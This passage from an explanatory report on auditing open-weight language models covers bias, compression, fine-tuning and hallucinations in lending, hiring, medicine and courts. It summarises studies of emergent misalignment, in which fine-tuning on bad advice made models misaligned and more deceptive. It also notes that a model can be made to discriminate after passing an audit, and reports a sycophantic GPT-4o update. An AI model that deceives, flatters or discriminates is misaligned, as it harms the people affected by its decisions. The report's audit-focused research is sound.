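- **Names and cues.** Use at least five names per group, and add the cues that appear in the institution's own files, such as addresses, colleges or dialect. Report each cue separately. In a separate session, ask the model which group it infers from each one.
- **Realistic files.** Include everything the working system would see, with plenty of borderline cases, and ask for the same output that staff will use. Put every group's names on the same files. If the system compares applicants, rotate their order.
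- **Repeated runs.** Run each file at least three times under every name, and report the noise floor for each type of decision. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 files with three runs each to detect a shift half as large as the model's random variation in scores.
- **A planted effect.** Alter the recorded results for one group by a known amount and check that the analysis recovers it. Include a gap as small as the smallest one that would matter.
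- **A detection limit.** For yes-or-no decisions, the smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of discordant pairs and *n* the number of independent pairs. With 9% discordant, 1,000 pairs can detect a gap of about 2.7 percentage points. Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 7,000 pairs.
- **The deployed configuration.** Test the exact weights, numerical precision, prompt, temperature and software that the institution will use, as Young and Matthews also recommend. Repeat the audit whenever any of them changes.

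## Experiments on model weights: internal signals, compression and further training

A firm that uses a model through an online service sees only its answers, sometimes with the probabilities of a few words. A firm that downloads the weights can also read the model's activations, alter them as it runs and see whether the answer changes. It can compress the model or train it further, but either step can invalidate an earlier audit.

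### Race in the activations of a mortgage model

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England, looks for internal signals of race in a model whose decisions appear equal. The May 2026 version is a preliminary draft and gives their own views, not the Bank's. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, with each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. In 22 pairs it approved only one of the two applicants, choosing the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

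Gemma-3-12B processes text in 48 successive layers, each of which produces a long list of activations. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. At each layer they calculated a mean-difference vector:

mean-difference vector = average over all pairs of (activations with the Black name − activations with the White name)

Income, credit score and loan size are the same within each pair, so their effects largely cancel, leaving a vector that represents the average effect of changing the name. Its length grew from about 0 at the first layer to about 1,200 at the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 at the last.

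Between layers 24 and 46, the gap between the groups grew mainly because all the activations grew. The vector was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layers. A model's representation of a name will also reflect who usually has that name, so separation between the groups is not by itself evidence of prejudice.

To test whether the signal could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied the vector by a number *k*, from 5 to 40, and added it to the activations:

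new activations = original activations + *k* × mean-difference vector

The experiment used 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 applicants with White names. At *k* = 40 in layers 18 to 24, adding the vector, which pushes activations towards the Black average, turned almost all these approvals into denials. Subtracting the vector, which pushes activations towards the White average, turned few of the denials for applicants with Black names into approvals. Gemma had already denied nearly three-quarters of all applicants, so any disturbance may produce a denial more easily than an approval.

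Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also had equal approval rates and a growing separation between the groups. In Qwen, the vector mostly changed decisions for applicants with Black names, the reverse of its effect in Gemma, and it worked in later layers. In Llama, the vector produced no reliable changes. Approve and deny, the two permitted answers, together fell below half of the total probability, which means the intervention had made the model incoherent.

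#### Whether this matters in ordinary use

Replacing a White name with a Black one changes the activations by one mean-difference vector on average, and approval rates barely moved when the researchers did this. At *k* = 40, the added vector is about 40% as large as the activations, a bigger change than any applicant's name would cause. The experiment shows that the model's decision can depend on the signal, but the matched applications, which show almost no gap, are better evidence of what happens to real applicants.

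The study's control could also be stronger. Vectors calculated from pairs of names of the same race changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that race matters more than the spelling of a name. But those vectors were also much shorter than the racial one, so the same multiplier changed the model's activations less. A random vector as long as the racial one would be a fairer comparison. The same problem affects a test in which vectors from layers 40 to 46 had especially large effects when inserted at layer 24, because vectors from those later layers were much longer.

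The internal signal is a good reason to repeat an audit after any change to the model. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that someone who controls the prompt or the weights can deliberately make a model discriminate even after it has passed the audit.

Activations may also help to detect false statements. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gave three compressed chat models true and false answers to the same questions, and reports that a weighted sum of the models' activations can tell the two apart. In at least two of its datasets, the false answers came from the test material rather than the models, whose own mistakes could be harder to detect.

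### Compression changes individual answers more than averages

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values: 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and 8 at 3 bits. This slightly changes the probability of every possible answer, so the model may switch between two answers that were nearly tied.

Such switches can cancel out in the overall rate, as discordant pairs can in a matched-case audit. If 70 of a lender's 1,000 decisions change from approval to denial and another 70 change from denial to approval, the approval rate stays the same, but 140 applicants get a different decision.

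In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compressed ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in five ways and compared each copy's answers with the original's on 13 bias datasets. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling can't explain the changes in their answers.

The BBQ dataset contains multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer when the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Average bias on BBQ hardly changed after compression. Yet even where the averages showed no significant change, 13% to 14% of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased. In one set of open-ended conversations, 21% switched. That figure is less reliable than the multiple-choice one because a safety model graded the conversations, and it produced many false alarms on some of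 the other open-ended sets.

When models were compressed to 8 bits, about 2% of the average bias measures changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. The original model's low-confidence answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as its high-confidence ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Before compressing a model, a bank can identify the cases where the model is least certain, then compare those decisions first after compression.

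Averages can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the compressed copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 percentage points, while those about men rose by 7. Hua and colleagues highlight larger changes, a fall of 14.1 points and a rise of 18.6. They describe both as occurring within one model, but the two figures come from different models. On a task about predicting loan defaults, the average bias measures barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring for lenders.

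*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect depends on the model. The table shows results for one compression method, AWQ. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The bias score measures stereotyped answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions, and lower is better.

| Precision | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B bias | Qwen2.5-14B accuracy | Qwen2.5-14B bias |
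|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 3.8 | 79.7 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit | 62.0 | 5.7 | 79.9 | 2.2 |
| 4-bit | 64.8 | 7.0 | 78.7 | 1.6 |
| 3-bit | 42.6 | 13.0 | 74.6 | 2.2 |

Llama's bias score nearly doubled at 4-bit precision while its accuracy rose slightly, so a bank that checked only accuracy would have approved the 4-bit version. Qwen's bias score stayed low at every precision.

Bias doesn't always increase as precision falls. In another test, the models used personal details to predict whether someone had a high income. The original Llama model had a gap of 6.1 points between men and women. After compression with a different method, GPTQ, the gap was 0.2 points at 4 bits and 13.8 at 8 bits. The test had only 200 prompts, so a few changed answers could move the gap by several points.

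Marcuzzi and colleagues also warn about measuring bias by comparing the probabilities of sentences. Compressed models often showed less preference for stereotyped sentences on this measure because they had become less certain about all the sentences. But when the same models had to write or choose answers, stereotyping tended to increase.

### Compression and factual accuracy

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well compressed models recall facts, using 9,696 questions on subjects such as people's parents and companies' chief executives. Compressed to 8 bits, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B lost less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the 4-bit copies tested lost 2 to 6 points.

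One 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, from Qwen's own download page, had an accuracy of 25%, compared with 73% for the original model and above 70% for two other 4-bit copies. It named the right chief executive for 2% of companies, compared with 58% for the original, and the right headquarters for 10%, compared with 68%.

The cause was probably a fault in that copy or in how it ran on this test. The same copy did about as well as the original on harder questions that combine two facts, and Marcuzzi and colleagues found a drop of only half a point on MMLU when they compressed the same model with the same method and precision. Wang and colleagues conclude that no loss was severe enough to rule out compression. That conclusion is reasonable for the method, but a bank that had installed this particular copy would have had a serious problem.

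Copies stored at more bits aren't always more accurate either. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions about patient records correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek built on the later Llama-3.3-70B and trained to reason, fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. An 8-bit copy rounds weights to 256 possible values and a 4-bit copy to 16, so the 8-bit copy should lose less information. The likely cause is therefore the 8-bit software or settings. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-70B needed 54 gigabytes of memory instead of 148, which may justify a loss of about three percentage points for a hospital with limited hardware.

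Such failures are exceptions. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1% to 4%, although one 8-bit model lost 17% on judging film reviews. Quantization can harm very small models more. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested how often models invent the names of software packages. The rate for a model with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 54% to 99% at 4 bits.

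#### Medical questions

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) compressed five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*. They recommend 8 bits as a safe default because no model lost more than 1.9% of its original score on multiple-choice questions. They report that BioMistral-7B, a medical model, lost 19.7% at 4 bits on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions.

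That figure is a relative change, from 21.3% correct to 17.1%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The model started below that, so the drop doesn't show that it lost knowledge. The more likely problem is how it formats its answers. The results for Med42-8B, another medical model, are better evidence. Its score on US medical licensing questions fell from 61.0% to 56.9% at 4 bits, while the two general models' scores fell by less than a point.

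Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits barely changed its exam scores, but the share of harmful medical requests it refused fell from 37.3% at full precision to 30.7%. Its score on conversations about emergencies also fell, from 0.29 to 0.21, but the test included only 19 conversations and the model graded its own answers.

Compression could therefore help explain why Young and Matthews' two copies of Gemma 3 chose the high opioid dose at such different rates. A hospital should use its own records to compare its compressed copy with the original case by case, because the two can have similar averages even when many individual recommendations differ.

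### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model to teach it a bank's products or a hospital's procedures can also teach it to guess, because each training example rewards the model for producing the given answer, whether or not it already had the fact. If many of the answers are new to the model, it gets practice at answering confidently without knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a proprietary Google model for *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions by whether the model could already answer them, then varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, including ones it could answer before. Stopping the training early prevented much of this increase.

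A bank could check for this by asking its model the same general questions before and after training. It should also ask about products that don't exist, where the right response is to say so.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Training a model on wrong answers in one subject can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 after training OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and called it emergent misalignment. The same year, Turner and colleagues found it in open-weight models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

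In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training OLMo 3 7B, a fully open-source model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised its rate of misaligned answers from under 5% to more than 40%.

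*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so careful proofreading might not catch the most harmful training examples.

#### Effects on hallucination and discrimination

A bank or hospital can learn little from a general misalignment rate about the errors that matter most to it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including hallucination and discrimination. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets designed to cause misalignment, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data.

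They report each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model hallucinated in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table gives average shifts over the datasets.

| Model | Hallucination | Discrimination | All eight behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
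| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The six older models became clearly worse on both kinds of error. Part of Ministral's increase in errors may be due to lost ability, because its scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions fell by an average of 6.7 points. The other models' scores mostly fell too little to explain the shifts in their errors.

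The two newest models changed least, but this may not hold under other training methods. The researchers used a common technique that trains a small set of added weights, which left part of the network untouched in 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers. Gemma 4 still became more deceptive, with a shift of 0.43. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

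For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained copies of the models on the same questions with good answers, and these copies showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. So the wrong answers caused the bad behaviour, and a firm with accurate training data faces much less risk.

A short, general safety check could miss the problem. After training on insecure code, the models had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but their discrimination shift was 0.18. A lender should therefore repeat its matched-case audit after fine-tuning, even if the model passes a general test.

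#### How robust the effect is

Other experiments found weaker or less lasting effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned both times. Larger models were more susceptible overall, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The training material may explain some of the difference, because bad advice tends to cause more misalignment than insecure code.

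Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still safe. In a medical version of the experiment, stopping training early prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

Mixing in ordinary data also helps prevent misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was normal conversation and the other half was bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Only one of the six models trained this way became clearly misaligned. It was a Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice, and 18% of its answers were misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that about 40 corrective examples were enough to reverse the misalignment, which suggests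 that it can be shallow.

A bank's old emails and case notes might contain outdated guidance or records of mis-sold products, mixed with a much larger amount of sound material. These experiments don't show how much bad material in such a mixture would cause harm if a model were trained on it. A firm can reduce the risk by removing advice that led to complaints or corrections, saving copies of the model during training, and testing each copy on subjects outside the training data.

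### Whether specialised models are more accurate

Medical or financial training doesn't reliably make a model more accurate. The table shows Twagirayezu and Mitra's results at full precision, as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would give 25% on the licensing questions and 50% on the hallucination test, which asks whether an answer is sound.

| Model | Built on | US licensing questions | Spotting hallucinations |
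|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-8B (medical) | Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | – | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | – | 53.3 | 52.9 |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | Mistral 7B | 41.0 | 51.5 |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | Llama 2 7B | 27.7 | 50.0 |

Med42 came first, but its lead over Qwen on the licensing questions is small enough to be due to chance. The other two medical models did worse than both general ones. They are also built on older models, and the study didn't test any medical model against its own base, so the table can't show how much the medical training helped or hurt.

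The scores may partly reflect how the models format their answers. When the researchers compressed Med42 again, using medical questions to guide the rounding, its MedMCQA score rose from 27% to 56% and its licensing exam score fell from 61% to 27%. Rounding the weights can't have added that much medical knowledge, or removed so much of the knowledge needed for one exam alone.

Training on medical text also doesn't teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. Meditron refused 10% of harmful medical requests and BioMistral 31%, compared with 37% to 75% for the three models trained to follow instructions. A hospital that chose either model because it was trained on medical text would need to add its own safeguards against harmful requests.

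Evidence from finance and law is just as mixed. Fin-R1 did best on single passages but badly on company comparisons, and OpenThai 2.0 Legal gained almost no legal knowledge from its extra training. A firm considering a specialised model should test both it and its base model on the same sample of the firm's own work, and count false statements separately from incomplete answers.

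## Evidence from systems in use

Courts provide the fullest public record of language models' errors in professional work, because opposing lawyers and judges check the cases cited in filings, and judges publish their decisions. In hiring, lending and medicine, the public evidence consists mainly of lawsuits, official investigations and small pilots, and little of it concerns open-weight models.

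### Court decisions on fabricated material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started a database of these decisions in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The courts in these cases usually found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Most entries concern invented citations, but some involve false quotations or misdescribed rulings.

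In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, New York lawyers used ChatGPT, a proprietary product, to research an injury claim against an airline. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

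Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it contained 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States, partly because American court records are easier to search. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. The rest involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges. In Britain, a separate count by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

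Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, so an entry does not always mean a punishment. Where those cases recorded a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These amounts can include the other side's legal fees.

Langham's (2026) figures in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* show US courts imposing monetary sanctions in a smaller share of cases, although she describes a continuing crackdown. Courts imposed them in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (9%). Lawyers' share of the cases barely changed, so a shift towards self-represented filers doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a penalty.

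### Whether false citations are becoming rarer

Robert reports that the number of hallucination cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

The real fall may be smaller, because Charlotin often finds decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, more than the 117 decisions he had recorded for the whole quarter, so some of the added decisions were probably from earlier quarters.

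The count also depends on more than the models' error rate:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false citations × share of those that a court notices and discusses

The database shows that false citations reach courts and cost people money, but not how often AI-assisted filings contain them. Nobody knows that rate, the number of AI-assisted filings, or the share of bad filings that courts discuss, and different combinations of the three can produce the same number of cases. If people made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, 2% contained false citations, and courts discussed a fifth of those, the database would gain 400 cases. It would also gain 400 if people made 200,000 filings, 0.5% contained false citations, and courts discussed two-fifths of those.

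Researchers can better estimate how often errors occur by checking whole sets of documents instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. The false references disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars, so factual errors can also be biased. Because the audit was based on the papers, it can't show which models invented the references. A similar study of courts would check every citation in a random sample of filings.

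### Which models made the errors

The database seldom identifies the model. In 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found that the entry for the AI tool was "Implied" or "Unidentified". An analysis on Social Science Space of incidents up to December 2025 also found that the model was not named in most of them. Judges often have to guess, as a Western Australian appeal court did in 2023 when it wrote that a self-represented man had perhaps used "an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT".

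Only 117 of the lawyers' cases name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity, and roughly 30 to 40 name products made for lawyers. Most of these tools use proprietary models, but a product's name doesn't always show which kind it uses. Perplexity, for example, built its Sonar model on Llama, which is open-weight. The database therefore can't show whether open-weight models cause more or fewer false citations than proprietary ones.

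### Eight generations of ChatGPT

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own search for cases with Charlotin's and counted over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They conclude that the number is growing steadily, but the chart they use shows a running total, which can't fall. Annual counts rose sharply up to 2025, but later quarterly figures suggest a decline.

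The researchers also tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. They worked backwards from real filings that contained hallucinations to write 92 prompts, each asking for a legal document with supporting cases. They gave the prompts to eight proprietary models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case.

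About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The true rates of bad citations are higher, because the test did not count citations of real cases that fail to support the argument.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gave courts more to check, and the cases were less famous. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations in other decisions, while the typical case that GPT-4o cited had as few as 105. A judge is more likely to notice an error about a landmark case than about an obscure one.

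GPT-5.1 is now several versions old. In the Thai law test described earlier, the newer GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the citations it gave from memory, while several open-weight models invented more than 20%. The two tests used different legal systems and definitions, but the Thai results suggest that a lawyer who drafts with a small open-weight model could encounter error rates similar to those of 2023.

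### Automated citation checks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether software could find bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs that were unlikely to contain AI-written text because they were filed before 2022, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written summaries of rulings. The errors included non-existent cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings.

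Each checker could search CourtListener and the web. The table gives results as percentages on 390 test items.

| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were right | Non-existent cases found | Misstated rulings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | 84.4 | 40.8 | 100 | 83.2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (proprietary) | 62.8 | 76.1 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (proprietary) | 66.9 | 16.9 | 100 | 60.3 |
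| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0 | 28.9 | 100 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.1 | 21.1 | 83.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 12.0 | 58.1 | 45.8 |

Using search tools and running on a single graphics processor, Qwen3.6-27B found every non-existent case. A law firm could therefore screen confidential drafts for these errors, the most embarrassing kind, on its own hardware. But the model missed half of the misstated rulings, and about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. Without search tools, it found only 31.5% of all errors.

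False alarms would be more common in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test. Many come from gaps in free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. No checker reliably found wrong page references, partly because of missing page numbers in free sources. A self-represented person without a Westlaw subscription faces the same gaps.

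Models can check claims more easily when they have the right text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full court opinion and asked whether it supported a claim. The strongest models were right up to 97% of the time. Models still accepted some unsupported claims, and they had the most trouble with claims that mentioned a plausible precedent missing from the opinion.

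The excerpts in Liu and colleagues' test were short, with a median of two citations, but GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of them. One brief in their collection had more than 1,000 citations. The checkers also found over ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, so they can be useful even on documents written without AI.

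### The Workday lawsuit

Workday sells software that many large employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that it discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

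In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, which matters because Workday was not the employer that rejected Mobley. In May 2025, she let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss newer parts of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly broke the law from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software rejects people because of proxies for disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure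 to add it. Separate claims concern Black applicants, women and people over 40.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. The type of model is also unknown. Mobley's complaint covers applications going back to 2017, before employers had modern language models, so at least some of the alleged discrimination must have come from older software.

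The claim about employment gaps is also relevant to language models because they read the same details in a CV, but an audit that swaps only names can't test it.

Claims Journal notes that few people have sued over AI hiring tools, even though surveys find that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. Applicants often don't know that software screened them. Rejected applicants also see only their own result, and showing that outcomes are unequal requires results for many people.

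### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them, and 13 had notices telling applicants about the tools.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

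City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. Their audit led the Comptroller to judge the city's enforcement ineffective.

The few published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. An employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published results are probably better than the unpublished ones. The summaries also don't have to name the model behind a tool, so an employer could comply with the law without revealing that it uses an open-weight model for screening.

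### Automated lending decisions

State officials have acted against lenders over automated underwriting, but their best-known cases involve older kinds of model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had not tested its underwriting models for unequal outcomes. One model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also alleged that Earnest gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. The settlement describes models that scored applications, not a language model, and no court ruled on the allegations.

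The allegations nevertheless match weaknesses that experiments have found in language models. An applicant's college is a proxy that a language model can read in any application. In the mortgage experiments, models gave reasons for denial that had no basis in the file. A lender that replaced its scoring model with an open-weight language model would therefore face the same questions from a state attorney general.

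In 2019, customers complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. This underwriting did not use a language model either. The regulator could check for discrimination because it obtained records for all applicants, including those who had not complained.

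### A hospital's week with DeepSeek-R1

Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on a German university hospital's own computers. They kept the model on a separate part of the network, blocked outgoing connections and monitored the system for breaches of that isolation.

For one week, 22 residents and radiologists could use the model in their daily work through ten prepared prompts. Afterwards, they rated its usefulness and stability from 0 to 10 and reported any critical errors they saw. They judged it stable and easy to use, and the researchers found it promising for tasks based on supplied text. The hospital, which has more than 10,000 employees, now uses the design for its official language-model service.

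The pilot shows that a hospital can run an open-weight model securely and that doctors will use it. It is much weaker evidence about the model's accuracy. The doctors chose when to use the model, probably for tasks where they expected it to help, and could report only the errors they noticed. A week is also too short to measure rare errors. If doctors had carefully checked 300 answers and found no critical errors, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 1%.

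A stronger study would have independent reviewers check a random sample of all cases, including those handled with the model and those handled without it. Penda Health and OpenAI did this in 2025 at clinics in Nairobi, using a tool built on the proprietary GPT-4o. Physicians reviewed a sample of records from 39,849 visits and estimated that clinicians who had the tool made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors. That figure doesn't apply to a hospital using a smaller open-weight model, but the hospital could copy the study's design.

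### Why locally hosted models leave less public trace

Young and Matthews write that hospitals increasingly run open-weight models on their own hardware, so the lack of public cases about these models doesn't mean that few people use them. Mistakes in a discharge letter or credit memo are harder for outsiders to find than a false legal citation, which is in a public document that an opponent has a reason to check. The letter or memo is confidential, and the patient or borrower may never see the source that would expose the mistake. This is true whichever model wrote it, but local hosting makes errors even harder for outsiders to find.

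When thousands of customers use the same proprietary model, they can compare problems, and the vendor can detect a fault across all of them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. The developer of a downloaded model receives no such information from an isolated network like the one in the radiology pilot. Each institution may also have compressed the model, trained it further or renamed it, so two hospitals that encounter the same fault might not realise they are using the same model.

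The private record can be much better, however, because an institution that hosts its own model can save every prompt, the documents that went with it, the settings and the exact weights. If a patient or a rejected applicant later disputes a decision, investigators can rerun the case, and can change the applicant's name or neighbourhood to see whether the answer changes. They can't do that with a proprietary model that the vendor has retired.

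## Trials of methods that reduce factual errors

An institution can try to reduce false statements by giving the model documents to work from, checking its answers afterwards, reading its activations for signs of error, training it to make fewer mistakes, or letting it decline to answer. Researchers have measured gains from each method, but each also misses some errors and in some cases adds new ones.

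### Retrieval

A typical retrieval system works in four steps, and each can fail:

1. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, as in résumé screening. A split can separate a rule from its exception.
2. The software turns the question into numbers too, and fetches the passages whose numbers are most similar. A passage can resemble the question and still come from the wrong country or an overruled judgment.
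3. The system puts these passages in the prompt, where irrelevant ones can mislead the model.
4. The model writes an answer, often with citations. It may overlook the right passage, misread it, or cite one that doesn't support the answer.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 preregistered legal questions to three proprietary research tools that use retrieval. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Vendors of legal research tools had advertised retrieval as a near-complete solution to hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

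Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were refusals or lacked proper support. Of its remaining answers, over 40% were false, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

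In an early trial run, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion laws using a constitutional test that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Searching by similarity can easily lead to this mistake because decades of judgments discuss the old test in the same words as the question.

#### Following the evidence through a medical system

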